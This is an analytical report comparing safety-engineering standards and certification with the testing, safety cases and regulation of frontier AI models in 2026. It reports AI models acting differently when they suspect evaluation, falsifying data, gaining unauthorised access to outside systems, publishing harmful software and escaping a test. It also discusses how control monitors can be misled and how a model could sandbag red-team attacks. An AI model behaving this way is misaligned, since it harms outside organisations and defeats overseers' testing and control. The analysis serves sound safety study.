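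OpenAI searched the written reasoning that GPT-6 Astra produces before it acts. In the simulated Codex tasks, 9.6% of the model's runs contained signs that it suspected it was being evaluated, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found such signs in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned at greatest length. According to Mowshowitz's highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

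If the model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, a tester could discard those tests and run more. At Apollo's rate of 41.1%, this would take about 1.7 times as many tests. But the tester can see only the suspicions that the model writes down in its reasoning. The tests that matter most may also be the easiest to recognise, because a situation that tempts an agent to do something catastrophic is rare in ordinary work and tends to look staged.

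In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Because Apollo had only three days for testing and there were signs of awareness, it did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

OpenAI has two pieces of evidence that its own simulation was more realistic. When it asked a model to pick the real run from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about being in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that stated suspicion explains the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it suspected a test without saying so.

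METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded from its work on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test, or at least wrote that they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment in September.

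All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the connection was open. Anthropic had also switched off the cyberattack safeguards that its released models have. This is normal in such exercises and reasonable if the network is closed, but nobody had made sure it was closed.

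In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation, attributing the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. Its researchers had restarted the model from points in the original run and changed the evidence it was given. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems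 were real.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet and stopped when it realised this was wrong. But when Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

A functional safety engineer would have listed "the test environment can reach outside systems" as a hazard. The matching safety function is a simple check in which a separate program tries to contact an outside address before each exercise and prevents the exercise from starting if it gets an answer. Engineers could specify this check, test it and set a failure target for it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

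Isolation can't be the only protection, because many useful agents need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Clearer instructions help, but they are not a safety function either. In simulated exercises for the GPT-6 Astra card, the institute saw the model attack outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly. A failure rate of 1 in 250 would still not meet even SIL 1 if many such tasks ran each day.

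Anthropic had not anticipated the incidents because it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. But the newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the figures to real situations. It says that how to design tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

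### Capability thresholds and probabilistic risk models

Some of these difficulties disappear if a developer asks what a model is able to do instead of how it will behave. All the leading AI companies have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. The argument for using them on a general-purpose model is that developers don't have to list its uses. If a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, it can't do so wherever it is used.

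That argument works only below the threshold. OpenAI judged that both new models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 card. The developer of such a model has to show that safeguards will work and that the model will not misuse its ability, which again requires identifying hazards, defining safety functions and setting targets. Thresholds also do little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong database, since that takes no unusual ability. Mylius suggests using STPA alongside thresholds to check what they leave out.

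Yu and colleagues favour probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. They found that 166 of the 210 sets of tests relied mainly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a justification for the levels.

They propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how often people make such requests. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Self-harm came up in about 5 in 10,000 real conversations and sexual content in about 593. The estimated frequencies are:

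- **Self-harm:** 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵
- **Sexual content:** 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 9 × 10⁻³

The second frequency is about 800 times the first, although the refusal rates look fairly similar. The paper prints 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content, which does not match its own formula. Neither frequency measures harm, because the method still requires a severity for each outcome, and a single answer about self-harm might matter far more than many of the others.

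A risk model could make the impossible test for our agent much smaller. Suppose the agent attempts a catastrophic act once in a million tasks, or once a day, and two independent monitors each miss 1 attempt in 200. Both would miss the same attempt once in 40,000 days, or about 110 years, which meets the target. Testers could support each monitor's miss rate by staging about 600 attempts and seeing no misses, instead of running 1.1 × 10¹¹ tasks.

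The weak point is the assumption that the monitors fail independently, as it was for separately written programs. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the 2026 incidents, the ones that could block actions as they happened reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But one designed to review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that sees only actions can't be misled by a model's reasoning, though OpenAI warns that it may be unable to tell subtle sabotage from an honest mistake. If both of the company's monitors read the same reasoning and accept the same false explanation, the agent could cause a catastrophe every 200 days.

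## Safety cases and outside assessment of frontier AI models

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to persuade others that the model's safeguards are good enough. AI companies and governments have borrowed methods for this from safety engineering, including graded levels, safety cases and outside assessors, but they do not always use these terms with the same meaning as in the older standards.

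### Capability levels and SILs

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

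OpenAI wrote this framework and can change it. An internal safety group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. By contrast, changing a SIL in IEC 61508 requires a vote of the national committees.

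The two scales also grade different things:

| | SIL | Capability level |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | How reliably a protective function must work | What harm a model could help to cause |
| What a higher grade means | Fewer dangerous failures | More dangerous abilities |
| How people set it | From the tolerable frequency of an accident and the other protection available | From tests of the model |
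| What follows from it | A failure target and a set of required techniques | A duty to add safeguards, with no failure target |

A capability level is closer to the severity ratings used for aircraft and cars, because it shows how much care is needed. It does not specify how well the safeguards must work. OpenAI's framework requires them to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

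Setting a SIL for the safeguards would not be straightforward either, because a SIL assumes that demands on the protection do not adapt to it. The pressure vessel described earlier needed a trip that failed on no more than 1 demand in 2,000. If a filter on an AI model missed 1 harmful request in 2,000, somebody could keep rewording the request. With 2,000 independent attempts, the chance of getting through at least once would be:

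1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the company closed the account after 20 refusals, the chance would fall to about 1%, but only until the person opened another account. Protection therefore depends on the combination of filters, account checks and monitoring, and a safety case is one way to argue that together they are enough.

### AMLAS: one learned component

In 2021 the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case for a single learned component. In the first of its six stages, developers define what the component does, where it will work and which of the system's safety requirements it must meet. In the second, they translate those requirements into terms that apply to a model. For the camera that stops a press, "stop when a hand is inside" might become a limit on the proportion of hands the model may miss.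 The other four stages cover preparing the data, training the model, verifying it and integrating it into the system.

Each stage has a standard pattern of argument, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. If the model fails verification, they go back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect better data.

AMLAS was designed for supervised learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to models that learn by trial and error. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones. A HAZOP found that about 20 time steps in the unsafe zones would put the goods at substantial risk. This led to three requirements:

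- The vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It avoids the obstacle, with a stated collision probability of 0.1, presumably a maximum.

The vehicle learns from what happens in a simulator, so there is no set of labelled examples to check. The questions about data quality become questions about the simulator, such as whether it reproduces real movement accurately and covers the conditions the vehicle will meet. Developers write one plan for training the model and another for their own tests, and a separate team writes the plan for verifying the model.

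The requirements also conflict with each other. The quickest route may cross an unsafe zone, so a vehicle rewarded only for arriving will learn to drive through it. Engineers can subtract a penalty for each violation, but if the penalty is too small, the vehicle will still earn more reward by taking the shortcut. Or they can count violations separately and set a limit on them. If these conflicts are identified early, the people who design the reward will know where they have to make trade-offs.

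Verification is manageable for this vehicle. If the simulator is realistic, about 30 independent missions without a collision would show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 10%, by the rule of three. But AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements it starts from are correct and leaves the evidence for that to the wider safety case, much as DO-178C does.

### A safety case for an untrusted agent

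Three requirements cannot cover everything a general-purpose model might do, so safety cases for these models tend to make narrower claims, commonly that a model cannot do a particular kind of harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a template for making this claim about cyberattacks, based on tests of the model's abilities. OpenAI can no longer argue this for models it has rated Critical in cybersecurity.

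*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, considers an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to send sensitive data out. It argues that the company's controls would stop the agent even if it tried. The case does not assume that the agent is incapable of sending the data out or that it has good intentions.

The main evidence comes from a test in an imitation of the agent's workplace. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, deliberately produces a version of the model that tries to steal data, and the testers record how often the controls stop it. The argument has this form:

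| | Claim |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The risk that the agent will leak sensitive data is acceptably low |
| Supporting claim | The red team has drawn out the model's full ability to steal data |
| Supporting claim | The controls work at least as well in real use as in the test |
| Supporting claim | The developer has estimated the risk in real use cautiously from the test results |

If the red team makes 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attempts would succeed. If the developer also assumes that the agent will make no more than ten serious attempts a year, the chance of a leak is below about 3% a year. Someone still has to decide whether 3% is acceptable, just as someone has to set the tolerable risk under IEC 61508.

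This design avoids part of the problem with models that recognise tests, because the testers tell or train the model to misbehave instead of waiting to see whether it does. But the claim about the red team is probably the weakest step. A model could deliberately hold back its best attacks to make the controls look strong, and the testers would see only failed attacks. Even a model that follows instructions might attack less cleverly in a short exercise than over months of real work. Both problems get worse as models become more capable than the people testing them.

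Lee and colleagues identify two further weaknesses in AI safety cases. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so developers argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, a task on which two experienced officials may disagree. Comparing the system with what it replaces is useful, but the people or programs being replaced were usually never certified themselves.

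The other weakness is that the owner of an AI application often rents the model from a supplier, who can change it without notice. After such a change, the safety case no longer describes the system in use. Lee and colleagues propose linking the case to live measurements, having an outside body validate it, and keeping approved versions in a registry so that overseers can trace what changed. This would show when a case was out of date, but someone would also need the authority to suspend the system until its owner had corrected the case.

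### Who can stop a release

The Nimrod Review showed that a safety case is worth little unless someone independent examines it properly. Several governments now examine frontier models, but few of these arrangements give them power over a release.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 directing agencies to design a voluntary scheme. According to the law firm Pillsbury, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. That decision depends on classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Another law firm, Taft, writes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order explicitly states that it creates no requirement for a licence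 or prior clearance.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although in October the government still had not published the framework or said clearly which models it covered.

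An aircraft maker can read the FAA's requirements before it starts a design, but an AI developer facing an unpublished framework cannot know what evidence would be enough. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. Officials have some reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing the attacks they use would help attackers and let developers train for the test. That reason is weaker for withholding the scheme's scope and decision procedure.

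The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models by agreement with their developers. The government set it up in 2023 without statutory powers to demand access or block a release. Its influence depends on what it finds and whether the developer acts on it, as with the tests it ran for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card.

The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but it is backed by the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks, to report to the European Commission's AI Office, and usually to bring in independent evaluators. They do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Since August 2026, however, the Act has allowed the Commission to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall models, and to fine those that refuse.

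The reporting duties have already had some effect. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office as well as to the public.

| Arrangement | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | No, it is voluntary |
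| US export controls | Yes, and they forced the withdrawal of two models in June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | No, it tests by agreement |
| EU code of practice | Not by itself, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act |

Six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

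Even a compulsory test might not stop a developer from releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate every frontier model. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, models could be released before their evaluations were complete.

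### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something closer to certification in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted regulation modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be either a government agency or private organisations licensed and inspected by the government. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

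Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the main terms:

- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess a frontier model whenever they began training it or started using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** Testing would be compulsory, and the government could block internal training and use as well as releases, through a defined administrative process.
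- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
- **A speed limit:** A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to develop its successors.
- **Pacing:** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three have close counterparts in aviation. The last two do not, because the FAA judges each aircraft and does not limit how quickly manufacturers improve them. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model can help design its next version before anyone has finished assessing it, and the last two respond to that problem. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has begun working with embedded evaluators.

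The demand to cover internal use also matters for safety cases. The agent in Korbak and colleagues' example works inside the company that built it, so a check at release would come too late to prevent a leak.

Amodei's proposal would leave existing liability in place and let states pass stricter laws in most areas, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that met the federal rules but failed to take reasonable care would still be liable for the harm.

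### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote the reasoning that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A $10 million assessment, for example, would cost 2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and half for one with $20 million.

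How far this objection applies depends on who the law covers. The version of Anthropic's framework that Quartz (2026) describes would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The $20 million company would be exempt. In October, however, Sacks warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a draft bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

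A rough calculation supports Sacks on the threshold. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁵ operations would take:

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and newer chips make it cheaper. A law that used only this threshold would therefore apply well beyond the largest companies. Keeping the conditions on revenue and spending would answer most of the objection about cost, but it would also leave out some capable models from small developers, including ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards.

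Some people who, like Amodei, want regulation have criticized his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. These objections are a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but they don't show that the rules are unnecessary.

### What each side can cite

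The 737 MAX is the clearest precedent for Amodei's argument. Evaluators with employee-like access could have read the detailed assumptions that Boeing kept in its internal documents. They would also differ from the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA, as long as they did not work for the developer.

Sacks can also cite the case of the FAA and Boeing, since the House committee's Democratic staff described it with the phrase "regulatory capture". But they meant that the regulator had become too lenient towards a company, whereas Sacks means that large companies are seeking rules their smaller rivals can't afford. A better precedent for Sacks is LDRA, the tool vendor that helped write DO-178's coverage objectives. Avionics developers also complained about the cost of MC/DC, and a large company can spread that cost over more sales.

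But established companies in these industries generally fought strict requirements. Defence contractors tried to have the draft of 00-55 withdrawn, and large European companies repeatedly kept formal methods from becoming compulsory in IEC 61508. Anthropic's support for binding rules is therefore unusual. It could reflect real concern about the risks, a commercial advantage or both, and we can't tell which from the history of certification.

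Critics also doubt that a government would know what to require. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) argues that regulators have decades of experience with aircraft and drugs but none with frontier AI. It also quotes Amodei's admission that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests. Regulators have started with little experience before, as the vague first version of DO-178 showed, but its drafters could expect every program to have written requirements for an assessor to check it against. An AI regulator would have to decide whether a model was safe enough without such requirements, which makes the fear of arbitrary decisions more reasonable.

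The choice of assessor matters for both objections. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a framework that would have each developer engage at least one independent evaluator. Makers of safety equipment already choose their own certifiers, and the 61508 Association found that even accredited certifiers sometimes issue poor certificates. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Such an assessment would need enough specialists, which the FAA lacked on the 737 MAX.

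## The cases compared: time, control of drafting and evidence of benefit

The standards in the earlier sections took from under a year to about fifteen years to write. Each start date below marks the earliest known work on the standard by the body that published it.

| Standard | Start | First publication | Later editions | Who drafts it | Who checks compliance | What gives it legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
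| DO-178 | May 1980 | January 1982 | 1985, 1992, 2011 | Open committees of RTCA and EUROCAE | The aviation authority, or engineers acting for it | The authority accepts it as a way to meet airworthiness rules |
| Def Stans 00-55 and 00-56 | Early 1980s | 1991 | Several, including a goal-based 00-56 in 2004 and a revived 00-55 in 2014 | The Ministry of Defence (MoD) | The MoD's project team | Contracts |
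| IEC 61508 | September 1985 | 1998 to 2000 | 2010, third expected in early 2027 | Experts whom national committees nominate | The company or a certifier it hires | Contracts, and regulators who judge companies by it |
| ISO 26262 | 2005 | November 2011 | 2018 | Experts whom national bodies nominate | Assessors whom the carmaker appoints | None directly, but customers and courts expect it |
| UL 4600 | By June 2019 | April 2020 | 2022, 2023 | A small team, then a voting panel | An independent assessor | None directly |
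| ED-324/ARP6983 | 2019 | Target of December 2026 | | A joint EUROCAE and SAE committee | The aviation authority | Acceptance by the authority, once published |
| AI Act standards | June 2021 | First one approved in June 2026 | | Experts whom national bodies nominate | The provider or an outside body | Citation in the EU's Official Journal |

### Fast and slow documents

RTCA and EUROCAE worked by consensus on every version of DO-178, so the procedure alone cannot explain why later versions took longer. The first version took 20 months, DO-178B about three and a half years, and DO-178C more than six and a half. In 1980 no company had a certified product that depended on the standard. By 2005 aircraft makers and their suppliers had trained staff, bought tools and organised projects around DO-178B, so any change could cost some of them money.

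The DO-178C committee spent time arguing about its own instructions. Pothon reports that one instruction was originally to keep changes to a minimum. After "many procedural discussions", members agreed to make whatever changes current practice required, while staying compatible with DO-178B and considering the economic impact. The committee also wanted to merge DO-178 with DO-278, the equivalent for ground-based air traffic systems, but RTCA and EUROCAE rejected the merger, partly because some companies feared it would disrupt projects already under way.

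The documents produced quickly avoided much of this bargaining. The first DO-178 set no specific objectives, so there was less to object to, but Elliott says people soon agreed that it needed revising. For UL 4600, a small team wrote a complete draft before the voting panel met, and the text let developers choose their own techniques.

Because the MoD needed nobody's agreement, it could skip negotiation and issue 00-55 only two years after sending out the draft. This left its disagreement with defence companies unresolved, and it declared the standard obsolete in 2005.

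Official recognition can also take time after publication. The FAA did not recognise DO-178C until 2013, and nor did its European counterpart, EASA, which did so through *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013). The EU has never formally recognised IEC 61508. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide by the consultancy Gofore, notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, although companies use it widely.

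### Emmet and Bloomfield's study of a committee

In 1997 Emmet and Bloomfield, in *Viewpoints on Improving the Standards Making Process*, tried to find out why a standard could take ten years. They worked at Adelard, the consultancy that later helped rewrite 00-56. They observed and interviewed members of EWICS TC7, a European committee that wrote guidelines on the safety and security of industrial computers. Many of its members also sat on national and international standards committees.

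They analysed the committee much as a safety engineer would analyse a plant. They drew a model of the process and asked how each step could fail. A review, for example, fails if the reviewer has no time or the wrong version of the document. They then used checklists from research on human error and group behaviour to examine the steps that depended mainly on people.

In their model, documents circulate between four levels. An individual writes a section, a small group reviews it, the full committee reviews the combined text, and outsiders comment on the result. Reviewers at any level can send the text back. Members may also consult their employers between meetings and change their minds.

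A simple calculation shows how much these returns matter. Suppose a committee meets every three months, as EWICS TC7 did, and a text has to pass three reviews, with one attempt at each meeting. If each review has an even chance of sending it back for another attempt at the same level, the text needs two attempts per level on average:

3 levels × 2 attempts × 3 months = 18 months

If reviewers send a draft back four times out of five, it needs an average of five attempts per level, or a total of 45 months. Faster typing or email would save almost no time, because the authors have three months to make their changes.

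Emmet and Bloomfield found ordinary problems in producing documents, such as missing drafts, unfinished "homework" and members who had taken on too much. But they concluded that consensus was "the real barrier to timely standards production". Work stalled when someone reopened a point others thought was settled, or when an author's revision did not match what the group believed it had agreed. Often the only record of an agreement was members' memories, so it could be lost when the membership changed.

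They mainly advised committees to agree on principles before writing detailed clauses, identify the hardest disagreements early, and record how they settled each clause. They also wanted committees to hear minority views early, because an ignored objection could return later and do more damage. They warned that email might speed up the paperwork while making it harder to build agreement.

Emmet and Bloomfield did not measure how many months of delay each problem caused, so their ranking of the causes is a judgement. They checked their analysis against the problems that members reported, but they had also used members' accounts to build the model. They thought EWICS TC7's organisation was typical, but admitted that it might give too optimistic a picture because its members had fewer hidden political motives than members of some other bodies.

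### Does the finding fit the cases?

DO-178C fits Emmet and Bloomfield's account of reopened agreements well. Some committee members attacked the approved text on object-oriented programming a year after the vote. The committee also wrote down the reasons for its objectives too late to settle arguments.

The same case suggests that their main remedy may be hard to apply. The committee's members agreed on nearly all the objectives but not on the reasons for them. If they had insisted on agreeing on principles first, they might never have reached the clauses. The drafters of IEC 61508 similarly used flexible wording to get past national differences.

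The third edition of IEC 61508 shows how hard it is to tell whether a standard takes long to write because people disagree or because they have little time to work on it. Commenting on the first full draft and voting on the second took about six months in total, but more than four years will have passed between the first full draft and publication. Most of the remaining time was presumably spent dealing with comments and rewriting. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, put meetings of the IEC team and two related German committees at 20 to 22 working days a year. At that rate, they would meet for fewer than 90 days in four years, which is about four months of full-time work. Revising several hundred pages at that pace would take a long time even if everyone agreed.

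Standards for machine learning are also delayed because the experts often don't know what to require. Emmet and Bloomfield didn't study this cause, since they looked only at the last stage of the process and assumed that somebody had already identified what the users of a standard needed. The aviation committee might have agreed on guidance for the two highest assurance levels in ED-324 if a proven method had existed. The AI Act drafts also had problems with their technical detail, which better committee management would only partly have solved.

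Research on internet standards suggests that disagreement causes delay. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body that writes many of the technical rules computers use to communicate over the internet. Its output slowed between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe linked this to conflicts over who would gain or lose from a standard as the internet became commercial. These were compatibility standards, and a company may profit if others have to adopt its technology. Safety standards also create winners and losers, but more often through the cost of compliance.

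### Who can afford to take part

In *Standards for Standards* (2013), Ladkin, who has served on IEC and German committees, proposed changes to the procedure. National committees nominate whomever they like to IEC's working groups, and IEC calls all of them "experts" without checking what they know. Ladkin wanted each group to include recognised specialists from the start. Other seats could go to people who know the procedure or have broader experience, since they are useful too.

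The second proposal was binding peer review. Before publication, a panel of internationally recognised experts would read the text, and the drafters would have to follow the panel's recommendations or negotiate changes to them. Ladkin took the idea from large EU-funded research projects, in which paid reviewers meet the researchers for several days each year. The reviewers can reject a piece of work, but must then give reasons and set conditions for accepting a revised version.

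Ladkin also wanted teachers and affected companies to be able to afford the text. IEC 61508 cost several thousand euros in 2013, too much for most universities. By contrast, an organisation in Germany could pay €400 a year for all the German standards relevant to its work. High prices also keep outsiders from criticising a standard, because they have to buy it before they can find its mistakes.

*Collected stopgap measures* (Morgan, 2018) quotes a 2018 email in which Martyn Thomas made the broader complaint that industry dominates standardisation "because few others can afford to participate fully". He thought companies were good at standardising plugs and sockets but could not set their commercial interests aside for the public good. He wanted independent experts to write safety standards and leave industry to decide whether to follow them.

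Ladkin estimated that one member's participation costs about €23,000 a year, or €115,000 over five years. The annual figure is made up of about £6,000 for travel to the meetings of the IEC group, at least €2,000 for the German committees, and €15,000 for about a month of working time. Three outside referees would cost €6,000 for a day's meeting, about a twentieth of the five-year total.

Andrew Banks, another engineer on the same mailing list, replied that almost anyone can join the national panel that comments and votes on a draft. Ladkin answered that this does not guarantee that a valid criticism will reach the drafters or that they will act on it, and gave cybersecurity as an example. Ladkin wanted developers to consider security weaknesses during hazard analysis and tell operators which ones they had considered. The 2010 edition already required the first, but some members wanted to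 remove that requirement. According to Ladkin, large companies argued that the standard should keep safety and security separate because they had separate departments for each. Ladkin was a party to this dispute, so the other side might describe it differently.

### The case for drafting by industry

People who have to apply a standard know which requirements are workable. Matthews, for example, doubted that anyone could build a fly-by-wire aircraft under the draft of 00-55, and an engineer from an aircraft maker would have raised that problem at the first meeting. Independent experts can also have commercial interests, as Thomas did in formal methods through Praxis.

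Consent also helps a standard to spread. According to Watrous, who was president of RTCA, the US military and the car industry had also used DO-178B for some of their software by 2005. Industry still leads this work. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) lists chairs from Collins Aerospace and the engineering company Belcan, a secretary from Boeing and a representative of the FAA.

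However, wide adoption does not show that a standard makes anyone safer. Companies may accept a standard because it requires little more than they already do. Ladkin's proposed peer review would leave the drafting to people with practical experience but make it harder for them to ignore a sound technical objection. That change seems small enough to be worth trying, but the choice of reviewers could decide the outcome, because even specialists as experienced as Littlewood and Daniels disagree about whether software reliability can be measured at all. Ladkin also accepts that companies might try to influence the reviewers, and suggests publishing the reviews.

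### The unplanned experiment

Neither side in this argument has good evidence that one way of drafting produces safer systems, because there is little evidence that the standards themselves make systems safer. Graydon and Holloway make this point about software standards in general in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. Relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment in which developers build the software first and find out later whether the systems are safe. If nobody collects suitable data along the way, the experiment is also unplanned and will probably not give a clear answer.

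They organised a workshop in 2014 to discuss how to plan it. The participants first had to decide what it means for a standard to work, and came up with four possibilities:

- It limits how uncertain people should be about whether the software is safe or correct.
- It makes developers less likely to make certain known mistakes, or more likely to catch them.
- It teaches developers good practice, or keeps incompetent ones out of the business.
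- It gives certifiers the power to demand a safer design or refuse approval.

The first meaning matters most to someone deciding whether to put a system into service, but it is the hardest to test. Under the fourth meaning, even a vague standard could work if the assessors were good. Several participants thought that the best teams would still build safe software without any standard. If so, the benefit of a standard would come from its effect on weaker teams.

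Researchers also have to choose whether to study safety or correctness. ISO 26262 covers how a carmaker develops electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, but not whether the carmaker fits it to the car. Graydon and Holloway point out that the decision to fit it might affect safety more than how it is developed.

They then discuss three things researchers could study. The first is the text of a standard. Anyone who can obtain it can check it for gaps, but companies may apply the same words in very different ways. The second is real projects, which would show those differences, but researchers would need fault records that companies are reluctant to release. The third is a common combination of methods, such as written requirements, reviews and MC/DC testing, regardless of which standard the company followed.

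Some of the proposed studies are fairly modest. Researchers could check whether several assessors interpret the same requirement the same way. They could plant known faults in a program and count how many a reviewer finds. McDermid suggested checking whether software developed to higher integrity levels has fewer dangerous faults. If a new edition adds a requirement to prevent programs from responding too late, researchers could see whether late responses become rarer. None of these studies would be enough alone. For example, disagreement among assessors would reveal a problem, but they might also agree and all be wrong.

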